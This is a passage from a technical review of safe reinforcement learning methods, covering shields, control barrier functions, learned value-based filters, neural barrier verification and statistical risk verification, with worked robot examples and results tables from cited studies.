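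Jansen and colleagues (2020) proposed probabilistic shields. As Könighofer and colleagues describe them, a model checker first computes the probability that the agent will stay safe after each action. The shield then blocks an action if this probability is below a fixed threshold or too low relative to that of other actions. Giacobbe and colleagues applied the technique to 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties, looking only a limited number of steps ahead.

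With a fixed threshold that allows a crash probability of up to 0.1 per action, the robot may move from cell 2. But this threshold does not limit the risk over the whole run. If the robot approaches the wall ten times, the shield permits every approach, and the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.909¹⁰, or about 61%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can both keep every agent within a given crash probability and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway. For example, suppose the robot's crash probability must be at most 0.085. The robot can reach cell 2 through cell 3, with probability 0.81, or by slipping straight from cell 4, with probability 0.1. Moving on from cell 2 adds 0.081 to the crash probability in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A robot that moves on in only one of these cases stays within the limit, but one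 that moves on in both reaches 0.091. In any single run, the shield observes only one of the two arrivals, so it can't determine what the robot would have done after the other. Permitting both moves therefore lets some robots exceed the limit, while blocking either one interferes with a robot that makes only that move and would have stayed within the limit.

The paper offers several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the runs that didn't happen, so it permits both moves and lets the robot exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and always keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more actions than a strict shield.

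A better compromise is to start with a strict shield and add permissions one at a time. After each addition, the algorithm computes the highest crash probability of any agent the shield would allow and withdraws the permission if that probability exceeds the limit. The order matters because, if the robot's shield first permits moving on after a slip from cell 4, which uses only 0.01, it can no longer permit the far more common case. The online version of this shield learns from the agent's runs and updates only between them, because updating during a run can break the guarantee.

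The table compares three kinds of shield on agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The threshold shield here limits how much risk an action may add.

| Problem | Limit | No shield | Strict shield | Threshold shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (94%) |
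| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |

In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the strict shield blocked 98% of its choices. In the other two problems, the threshold shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. The online shield kept the agent within the limit each time. In a few other cases, the threshold shield also kept the agent within the limit and allowed more choices than the online shield, but a user couldn't have relied on this in advance.

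### Several agents

A single shield for many agents soon becomes too large to compute because of state explosion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed using several "factored" shields, each responsible for a part of the state space. They also required a shield to change the actions of as few agents as possible. Factored shields don't share information. If an agent tries to enter a region that another shield covers, its own shield can't determine whether the agent already there is about to leave, so it may block a safe move and make the agent wait at the border unnecessarily.

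*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), the only study that Newcomb and Ochoa place in the shielding family, addresses this problem by letting shields merge and split during operation. Each agent starts with its own shield. At every time step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together, gives each group a joint shield, and splits that shield when the agents move apart. If all the agents gather in one place, the method uses a single central shield and has the same drawbacks as one.

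Each shield covers only the states its agents can reach within the next k steps, which keeps the computation small enough for real time. The algorithm computes a new shield when the old one expires or an agent is about to leave the covered states.

Xiao and colleagues state that every action is guaranteed to be safe at every time step. Their proof relies on each agent always having a current shield. It also seems to need k to be large enough for the agents to stop or escape. With the robot on the slope, a shield with k = 1 would permit moving from cell 4, because the robot would not collide in cell 3 or cell 2. The robot could then be in cell 2 with no safe action left. A shield with k = 2 would detect the danger in time.

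The experiments used grid worlds and a continuous world. In the grid worlds, four agents each had to reach a target without colliding. Both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions during training, but agents with dynamic shields earned higher rewards and needed fewer steps. In the continuous world, agents have momentum and need more distance to brake at higher speeds. Factored shields could not be computed for this world because they have to cover the whole state space in advance, and the world has no boundaries.

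In the continuous world, Xiao and colleagues compared dynamic shields with a penalty for collisions and with control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach danger. All the methods used the same learning algorithm. The table gives results for a task in which the agents spread out to their targets. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Collisions, penalty only | Collisions, either safety method | Reward, penalty only | Reward, barrier functions | Reward, dynamic shields |
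|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0 | −84 | −75 | −77 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 0 | −119 | −118 | −112 |
| 12 | 38.2 | 0 | −141 | −138 | −129 |

A penalty clearly isn't enough, and its results get worse as the group grows. The advantage of dynamic shields over barrier functions is less certain, because the rewards varied by about 10 between test runs and the averages come from only ten runs.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead gives each agent its own shield, based on assume-guarantee reasoning. Each shield's guarantee may depend on what the other shields ensure, so there is no need to model all the agents together.

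### The need for a model

The most common objection to shielding is that it requires a model, and many people use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback but consider it unavoidable. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, something has to specify which are which before the agent tries it.

One response is to learn the model. In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to predict each agent's next position and built the shields from its predictions. They also removed the braking action. The safety rate stayed above 90% with eight agents and fell by no more than five percentage points when the group grew from four to eight. This rate is presumably the share of time steps without a collision, although the printed formula counts the steps with a collision. If so, agents could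 collide in up to one step in ten, which is far from the original method's guarantee. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how errors in the learned model build up.

A shield can also learn to predict danger directly, without a model. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps. Their shield slightly adjusts any action that would lower this estimate. With the shield, the robot fell less often when they pushed it or changed the terrain. But the network has to learn from falls during training, and there is no proof that its estimates are correct.

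Even with a correct model, a shield computed in advance can be too large, because it has to store the safe actions for every reachable state. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that runs between decisions and analyses only the next few. The analysis has no limit on how long it can take, so this method suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer.

Research from 2026 gives an idea of the present scale. The largest model in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* has about 87,000 states, and its online shield still checked more than 900 choices per second. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) reached ten state variables for continuous motion. They describe this as a range where earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical. Their task was to fly a simulated quadrotor through a loop. The system permits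 an action only if a backup policy could still return the quadrotor to a small region known to be safe. The backup policy is a trained network, but it needs no separate proof, because the system simulates the return path each time and checks that it reaches the region. The quadrotor stayed safe in every test, and the system outperformed every method it was compared with. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly and involve no randomness, which is much easier to arrange in simulation than in real flight with wind.

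### The effect on learning

In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shields mostly helped agents learn, even though they prevented mistakes the agents could have learned from. With a shield, a simulated car learned faster to drive around a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield did not affect performance.

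The details of the shield matter. In one grid world, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the shortest route. Shielded agents that submitted a single action, or that received penalties, ended up with a worse route.

A safety filter does the same job as a post-posed shield, usually for continuous states. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a good enough filter does not reduce long-run performance. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns in a world where every action has a safe effect. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary reinforcement learning problems of this kind also converges in the filtered version. The policy it finds, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never risks a failure.

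The filter makes any policy the agent chooses safe, and it leaves policies that are already safe unchanged. The best result the agent can achieve with the filter is therefore the same as the best result a safe policy can achieve without it.

The theorem has four main assumptions, apart from some technical conditions:

- The filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained.
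- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. For a finite model, the safety game provides such a filter, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that computing one for systems with continuous motion is undecidable in general. A more cautious filter can rule out the best safe policy. For instance, if the robot's shield also forbade moving from cell 3, the robot could never reach cell 1. The theorem compares the agent only with policies that carry no risk, so it doesn't contradict the robot's drop from 0.909, the best possible with a small risk of crashing, to 0.09, the best possible without one. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, but in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the filtered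 agents eventually matched or exceeded the unfiltered ones, with no violations during training.

The theorem requires the filter to stay on after training. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of robots with a standard learning algorithm and a filter that prevented collisions. When they switched the filter off, the robots collided in 98% of test runs. The filter had replaced many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, so the robots had learned that the unsafe actions led to good results.

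Removing the filter would save computation, because it has to coordinate every pair of robots and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, one joint correction took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained policies only on the corrected actions and taught them to copy the filter's corrections in artificial situations just before a collision. Policies that used only local observations then had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without a filter, and each robot needed 0.6 milliseconds per decision. Policies that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of runs in the most crowded setting. A bound on the collision probability exists for the simpler of the two types of robot motion they studied, but it holds only if the artificial situations cover those that the robots later encounter.

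## Control barrier functions: a safety margin the controller may not use up too fast

A shield computed from a safety game needs a model with finitely many states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. For continuous systems, engineers can use a control barrier function, which assigns each state a safety margin h. The controller may use up this margin, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller.

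### The condition and the filter

The safe set consists of all states where h ≥ 0, and it must exclude every state that violates the requirement. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

A system that always obeys this condition can't leave the safe set. The derivative of h·e^(αt) is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh). The condition makes this nonnegative, so h·e^(αt) never decreases. After t seconds the margin is therefore at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so it can approach zero but can't become negative.

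A neural network may choose actions that break the condition. A safety filter therefore replaces the network's action u_net with the closest action that obeys it:

minimise (u − u_net)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, explain that this problem is a quadratic program if the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which makes dh/dt linear in the action u. Fast solvers exist for quadratic programs.

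For the continuous robot, let h = gap − 0.5. The network sets the speed v, so dh/dt = −v, and with α = 1 the condition becomes v ≤ gap − 0.5. Suppose the gap is 1 metre and the network outputs 1.2 metres per second. The filter lowers this to 0.5, the highest permitted speed. If the network keeps choosing speeds above the limit, the gap after t seconds is 0.5 + 0.5e^(−t), which is 0.68 metres after one second and 0.57 after two.

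A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With α = 3, the limit at 1 metre would be 1.5 metres per second, and the filter would leave the network's speed unchanged.

This assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously. If the robot holds each speed for Δt seconds, a step can multiply the margin by 1 − αΔt, so the robot is safe only if αΔt is at most 1. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for barrier functions that aren't linear, with an error term that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The paper notes that training simulators typically use steps of 0.01 seconds or less.

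Solving the quadratic program can be a problem in an aircraft, for example, because engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight situation, and it might miss a deadline or make numerical errors. With a single constraint, a short formula gives the answer without a solver. For the robot, that answer is the smaller of the network's speed and αh. Mestres and colleagues extend the formula to any number of constraints by dividing the states into regions according to which constraints limit the action. Their filter calls a solver only when the system enters a new region.

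Barrier functions can also conflict. If a robot must keep its distance from a wall ahead and a vehicle closing in behind, each requirement may permit some speeds while no speed meets both. The program then has no solution. Mestres and colleagues' formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that a permitted action always exists.

### Limited braking and unknown forces

A distance alone isn't a suitable margin for a robot with momentum. If the network sets the acceleration instead of the speed, dh/dt is still −v, and acceleration can't change v instantly. With the same brakes as in the Simplex example (2 metres per second squared), a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a gap of 1 metre has h = 0.5 but needs the whole metre to stop.

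The margin must therefore include the braking distance:

h = gap − 0.5 − v²/4.

Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore meets the condition in every state in the safe set. At a gap of 1 metre and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, h is 0.14, and with α = 1 the filter makes the robot brake at at least 1.77 metres per second squared. The safe set is essentially the invariant behind Hunt and colleagues' monitor for the same kind of robot.

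The filter also needs the correct equations of motion. Suppose the speed-controlled robot stands on a slope that adds 0.1 metres per second towards the wall, and the filter's model omits it. If the network keeps choosing speeds above the limit, the robot settles 0.4 metres from the wall, even though it can reverse. A robust control barrier function allows for the worst disturbance within a stated bound. Here it would lower the permitted speed at 1 metre from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second, which is slower than necessary when the ground is level.

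### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that one fixed controller is safe. It must meet a similar condition, but for the action this controller takes rather than for some available action. The robot's earlier controller sets the speed to ReLU(d − 1) when the gap is d. This speed never exceeds d − 0.5 while the robot is in the safe set, so h = d − 0.5 is a barrier certificate for this controller with α = 1.

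A barrier certificate requires no filter during operation, but retraining the network invalidates it. A control barrier function doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining, but its filter must keep running during operation. In discrete time, the safe set of a barrier certificate is an inductive invariant, the kind of condition SMT solvers check for closed loops.

Zhao and colleagues (2023) approximate a trained controller with a polynomial and then search for a barrier certificate. If they find one, every run of the original controller is safe. Newcomb and Ochoa class this study under integer programming.

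### Finding a barrier function

For a simple machine, an engineer can derive h from the physics, as with the braking distance, but it is easy to get this wrong when the actions are limited. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares three functions for keeping a disturbed pendulum within 60 degrees of upright. The first, from earlier work without a torque limit, isn't a valid barrier function once the torque is limited. The second, derived by hand for the limited torque, is valid but excludes many states from which the pendulum could still recover. The third, a trained network, came close to the largest possible safe set. The filter built from each function kept the pendulum safe in all 20 of its simulated runs, so the tests didn't reveal that the first function was invalid.

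Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when h and the equations of motion are polynomials. The barrier conditions then require certain polynomials never to be negative, which is hard to check directly. But a polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, can search for such sums.

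This program soon becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. For polynomials of degree 8, its main matrix has 15 rows with two state variables, 210 with six and 91,390 with 36. Zhao and colleagues used this method, so they first had to replace the network with a polynomial.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability aims for the largest safe set. It computes the smallest margin that will occur on the rest of the run if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. In discrete time, this value V satisfies

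V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) },

where g(x) is the current margin, u the action, d the disturbance and f(x, u, d) the next state. V is at least zero exactly where the controller can stay safe forever, so no barrier function has a larger safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that V is itself a robust barrier function in discrete time. The safety game behind a shield also finds the largest safe set, but it gives only a yes or no for each state.

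For the robot with limited brakes, the best policy is to brake fully, which stops it after another v²/4 metres. The robot's smallest future margin is therefore gap − 0.5 − v²/4, the same function as before. Most systems have no such formula, so programs compute V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs 10¹².

### Turning a value function into a barrier function

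In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total future reward from each state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. Tan, Acero and colleagues (2024) turn such a function into a barrier function in *Safe Value Functions*, the only study that Newcomb and Ochoa place in this family.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in an acceptable state. A violation gives a reward of 0 and ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value V of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If a violation is inevitable within ten steps, V is at most (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ), or about 9.6. If every state from which a violation is inevitable leads to one within ten steps, h = V − 50 is positive wherever the agent can stay safe forever and negative everywhere else.

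An earlier version of the work, *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* by Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), proves that the learned values can be quite inaccurate and still give a valid barrier function, given a suitable threshold and α. In this example, they could be wrong by up to about 45. But the error has to stay within this limit in every state, which training doesn't guarantee.

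The 2023 experiments, on a simulated cart that balances a pole, showed that a value function can produce a good policy and still be useless as a filter. With an ordinary value network, the agent balanced the pole for an average of 493 out of a possible 500 steps, but the resulting h met the barrier conditions in only 48% of sampled states. When Tan and colleagues used h to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for about nine steps.

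Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised the share of valid states to 75%. Training it on unsafe states as well, where the correct value is zero, raised the share to about 100%. Some runs still failed with the best filter.

Tan and colleagues describe their check as a statistical argument rather than a formal proof, and point out that a proof is impossible without some knowledge of how the system moves. The 2024 version also investigates whether formal verification is feasible. Another drawback for real machines is that the agent probably has to violate the requirement many times to learn what is unsafe. In further tests on three simulated walking robots, Tan and colleagues avoided new violations by training on recorded data.

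### Verifying a learned barrier function

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a network trained on finitely many states may violate the barrier condition almost everywhere else, even with zero training error. To address this, the paper divides the state space into boxes, bounds the conditions over each box, and uses branch and bound during training.

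The barrier condition is harder to verify than a limit on a network's output, because it also involves the network's slope and the equations of motion. ReLU networks make this easier, since their slope is constant on each linear piece. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) checks the pieces that meet the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0.

For example, let h(x) = N(x) − 0.2, where N is the two-neuron network, so the safe set runs from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8. The controller must be able to stop x from falling at 0.2, where the slope is 1, and from rising at 0.8, where the slope is −1. The piece below x = 0 doesn't matter because the boundary doesn't cross it. If an outside force pushes x upwards at 0.5 per second and the controller can push back at only 0.3, x will rise past 0.8 whatever the controller does, so h isn't a control barrier function.

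In a larger network, the boundary may cross many pieces. *SEEV* (2024) trains networks to have fewer pieces along the boundary and uses over-approximations to make each check faster. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a valid certificate, so its algorithm can also prove that a candidate is invalid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the technique behind CROWN.

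*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduced cersyve, a benchmark for such verifiers that is now part of VNN-COMP. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each benchmark network combines the learned certificate with the controller and the equations of motion, so an ordinary verifier can treat them as one network. For the robot, the combined network would compute the next gap, d − 0.5·ReLU(d − 1), and then the margin at that gap.

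The verifier must prove that every state in the safe set meets the requirement and leads to a next state that is also in the set. Since the controller is fixed, the functions being verified are barrier certificates rather than control barrier functions.

An image benchmark has thousands of pixels rather than six variables, but an image proof usually covers only small changes to one picture, while a cersyve proof has to cover the whole bounded state space. The cersyve proof also depends on the model of motion, which in the robot dog task is itself a neural network fitted to the robot's behaviour.

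### Training with filters and learning without a model

A filter can also operate during training. Yang and colleagues combined one with a reward that penalises actions the filter would have to change. They tested the policies in 1,000 random two-dimensional environments with obstacles, where success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
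|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As in the shielding experiments, policies trained with only a filter came to depend on it. With the filter off, the combined method was barely better than the reward alone, so the reward probably accounts for most of the remaining safety. The difference was larger with random disturbances, at 91.7% for the combined method against 87.6% for the reward alone.

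Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot. The trained robot avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre steps without a filter, while a policy trained without the method failed on the steps. The training filter used simplified models of the robot, such as its position and velocity on the ground, so the barrier argument applies to the simplified motion and not to every joint.

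An ordinary filter needs a model even after training, because it has to predict how each action would change h. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning a function of both state and action, so the filter can evaluate an action directly. The method can guarantee safety if a safe expert controller is available to learn from and the learning error has a known bound. A reinforcement learning version needs no expert but has no formal guarantee.

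Oh and colleagues use the same idea to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value for systems too large for a grid. They train a controller against an adversary that learns to choose the most harmful disturbances. Their largest test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which the adversary could push with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with their filter and in 16% without one. A filter that intervened only at the last moment kept the robot safe in 38% of trials, and its abrupt switching prevented the robot from making much progress.

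The theorem about V doesn't cover these trained networks, because they only approximate V. Oh and colleagues suggest verifying the networks after training. At 95% confidence, 50 successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

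## Risk verification: bounding the worst runs from sampled data

A count of 50 successes in 50 trials ignores how close the controller came to failing and how bad a failure would be. Risk verification takes both into account. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, describe the method, and theirs is the only study that Newcomb and Ochoa place in this family. It has four steps:

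1. Run the system many times and give each run its robustness score, the signed margin by which it satisfies or violates the requirement.
2. Treat the score as a random variable, because starting positions and sensor noise differ from run to run.
3. Choose a measure of how bad the worst runs are, and bound it with a stated confidence.
4. If the runs came from a simulator, add an allowance for its difference from the real system.

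The first three steps need only recorded runs, so the network can be of any size and engineers don't need the equations of motion.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The method reverses the sign of the score to get a cost, Z. A positive cost means that the run violated the requirement. Two measures from finance then describe the tail of the distribution, where the costs are highest:

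- Value-at-risk: VaR_β(Z) is the smallest number α for which P(Z ≤ α) ≥ β.
- Conditional value-at-risk: CVaR_β(Z) is the minimum over α of α + E[max(Z − α, 0)]/(1 − β).

With β = 0.9, at least 90% of runs have a cost no higher than the VaR, and the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10%. Notation varies between papers. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses β for the size of the tail, so its β = 0.1 is β = 0.9 here.

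Suppose the continuous robot, which must stay 0.5 metres from the wall, has ten equally likely runs with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 metres. The average is a comfortable 0.52 metres. At β = 0.8 the VaR is −0.4, because eight of the ten runs have at least 0.4 metres to spare. The CVaR is 0.1, because the two worst runs have an average score of −0.1. If the worst run had ended in a collision, with a score of −0.5, the VaR would still be −0.4 but the CVaR would rise to 0.2.

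### Where the confidence comes from

A sample of runs gives only an estimate of the true distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error. With N independent runs and confidence 1 − δ, the share of sampled costs at or below any value differs from the true probability by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. If 94.3% of the sampled costs are at or below some value, then with 95% confidence the true probability of a cost at or below that value is at least 90%, so the 90% VaR is no higher than that value. The upper bound is therefore the 943rd-lowest of the 1,000 costs, whereas a plain estimate would use the 900th.

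Cleaveland and colleagues use a more cautious formula:

√(ln(π²N² / (3δ)) / (2N)).

This is the DKW formula with δ replaced by 6δ/(π²N²). These smaller error probabilities sum to exactly δ over all N, so the bound holds for every sample size at once. The formula comes from work on multi-armed bandits, where a program keeps drawing samples and may stop at any point. An engineer who fixes the number of runs in advance gains nothing from it and gets a much looser bound. With 1,000 runs, the permitted error rises to 0.095, and the bound becomes the 995th-lowest cost. With 300 runs, the error is 0.161, so the formula would need the 106% quantile and gives no bound.

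Bounding the CVaR takes one more assumption, a known worst possible cost b, because no sample can exclude a rare run that is far worse than the rest. For the robot, b is 0.5, the cost of a collision. If O₁ to O_N are the sampled costs in ascending order and O_(N+1) = b, the bound is

b − (1/(1 − β)) · Σ (O_(i+1) − O_i) · max(0, i/N − e − β), with e = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

In effect, the formula moves probability e from the lowest costs to b, then averages the costs in the worst 1 − β. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, e is 0.039, so 39% of the worst tenth counts as collisions. Even if all 1,000 runs had exactly 0.4 metres to spare, the bound on the 90% CVaR would be −0.05, not −0.4.

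The paper swaps β and 1 − β in this formula, which doesn't match its definition of CVaR. At β = 0.9, the printed formula would average the worst 90% of runs instead of the worst 10%. The mistake probably didn't affect the results, since every CVaR in the main results is higher than the corresponding VaR.

### The difference between simulator and reality

Suppose the real and simulated systems start in the same state, experience the same random events and never drift more than Δ apart. Their robustness scores then differ by at most Δ, so the real VaR or CVaR is at most the simulated one plus Δ. If the robot's real position differs from the simulated one by at most 0.2 metres, a simulated VaR of −0.4 means the real VaR is at most −0.2, and a simulated CVaR of 0.1 means the real CVaR is at most 0.3.

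Cleaveland and colleagues give three ways to find the allowance:

- Lipschitz constants limit how strongly each part of the system reacts to a change in its input. The bound computed from them grows with every time step, so it is often too loose for long runs.
- If the system is incrementally input-to-state stable, different disturbances can push its trajectories only a limited distance apart, however long the run. This avoids the growth but is a demanding condition for a trained controller.
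- Engineers can run both systems in pairs and measure the largest distance in each pair. This distance is itself a random variable, Γ, and its risk replaces Δ.

Measuring Γ requires runs of the real system, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could use those runs to compute the real risk directly. It may also be impossible to reproduce the same random events in a simulator and on a physical machine.

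Adding the risk of Γ also requires a subadditive measure, for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. CVaR is subadditive, but VaR isn't. For example, suppose the simulated robot has 0.1 metres to spare in 94% of runs and breaks the limit by 0.2 metres in the other 6%. The real robot behaves identically except in a different 6% of runs, where it gets 0.3 metres closer to the wall. The 90% VaR is −0.1 for the simulated cost and 0 for the difference, so adding them would imply that the real VaR is at most −0.1. But the real robot breaks the limit by 0.2 metres in 12% of runs, so its VaR is 0.2. The paper notes in an appendix that VaR isn't subadditive, yet applies the rule to VaR in two of its results tables.

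### A race car and an underwater vehicle

The first case study is a small race car that drives through a hallway and around a right-angle turn. A neural network steers it using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar). Cleaveland and colleagues trained six networks and simulated 50,000 runs of each network with each of three lidar models. The first model gives the true distances with a little noise. The second drops five random rays per run to imitate reflections. The third is a generative network trained on recordings from the real car.

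With the plain model, the 90% VaR was between −0.09 and −0.04 for all six networks, so all seemed safe. With either of the other two models, both the VaR and the CVaR were positive for all six. The network with the lowest VaR on the plain model had the highest on the learned model, so the plain simulation was a poor guide for choosing a network.

The tail was more informative. With dropped rays, one network had the lowest 90% VaR of the six, but it fell behind others as β increased and the measure covered only the most extreme runs. It ranked fourth on the learned model.

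The allowance was far too large to be useful as a safety bound. To get from the dropped-ray model to the learned one, Cleaveland and colleagues ran 5,000 pairs for each network. The resulting bounds on the CVaR were between 1.6 and 2.5, and the directly computed values were between 0.10 and 0.18. The bounds were therefore 11 to 21 times as large, although Cleaveland and colleagues describe them as "a bit larger". Comparing the bounds did still identify the two best networks.

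In the second case study, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must return to a safe distance within a time limit whenever it gets too close or too far away. Each of four controllers ran 5,000 times on a simplified model and 300 times on a detailed physics simulator, which was used in place of the real world. The table names each controller by the safe range used in its training. Negative numbers indicate safe behavior.

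| Controller | VaR, simplified model | VaR, physics simulator | CVaR, simplified model | CVaR, physics simulator | CVaR bound with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

Controller 30 shows why CVaR is useful. On the physics simulator, its VaR looks safe, but its worst runs violate the requirement badly. The simplified model didn't reveal this. It did identify controllers 10 and 50 as the best, but even their bounds are positive once the allowance is added, so the method couldn't certify any of the four controllers.

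The physics-simulator figures are also better read as estimates than guarantees. The paper's VaR formula gives no bound for 300 runs at this risk level, so the reported values must come from another calculation. Its CVaR formula would assign the worst possible cost to 71% of the tail. Neither case study measures risk on a physical machine, which Cleaveland and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the guarantee means

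A bound with 95% confidence comes from a procedure that gives a correct bound for at least 95% of samples. The bound applies to new runs from the same distribution, with the same range of starting positions, the same noise and the same controller. The 95% confidence covers each bound separately, so if an engineer computes bounds for six controllers, the guaranteed confidence that all six are correct is only 70%.

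A negative 90% VaR still allows violations in up to 10% of runs. Verifying much smaller failure rates requires much larger samples. Engineers need about 300,000 runs without failure to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails. They would need about 18 billion with the DKW inequality, because its error margin is the same across the whole distribution, including the far tail.

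A reader could therefore fairly object that this is statistics, not formal verification, and other studies in the same review support the objection. Newcomb and Ochoa cite Tao and colleagues (2025), who say that traditional techniques for learning agents offer at most statistical guarantees and that safety requires something more rigorous. Meyer (2023) calls statistical testing insufficient for autonomous systems with neural networks. Hunt and colleagues (2021) argue that a purely statistical guarantee for a learning agent would require an infeasible amount of training data.

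Cleaveland and colleagues argue that formal tools for closed-loop systems often assume full knowledge of the system, don't allow for randomness, and are conservative and slow. Their method relies on data instead of computation, so it can handle a car with a noisy lidar and a learned sensor model. They also distinguish it from ordinary statistical model checking, which estimates how often a property holds but can miss how severe the failures are.

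This is a good argument that the method is useful, but a bound on sampled runs is still not equivalent to a proof about all runs. The method is formal in a weaker sense, since it states the requirement in temporal logic and derives the bound from a theorem with explicit assumptions. Many researchers accept that sense. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles and counts statistical guarantees as one of three kinds of formal guarantee that data can support. The other two rely on Lipschitz constants or on known structure in the system, which let a proof extend from the sampled points to the points between them.

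### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also turns a sample into a guarantee, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule, which is to sort m held-out scores in ascending order and use the ℓ-th score as the threshold, where ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. A new score from the same distribution is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε.

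By symmetry, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked together with 99 held-out scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest held-out score.

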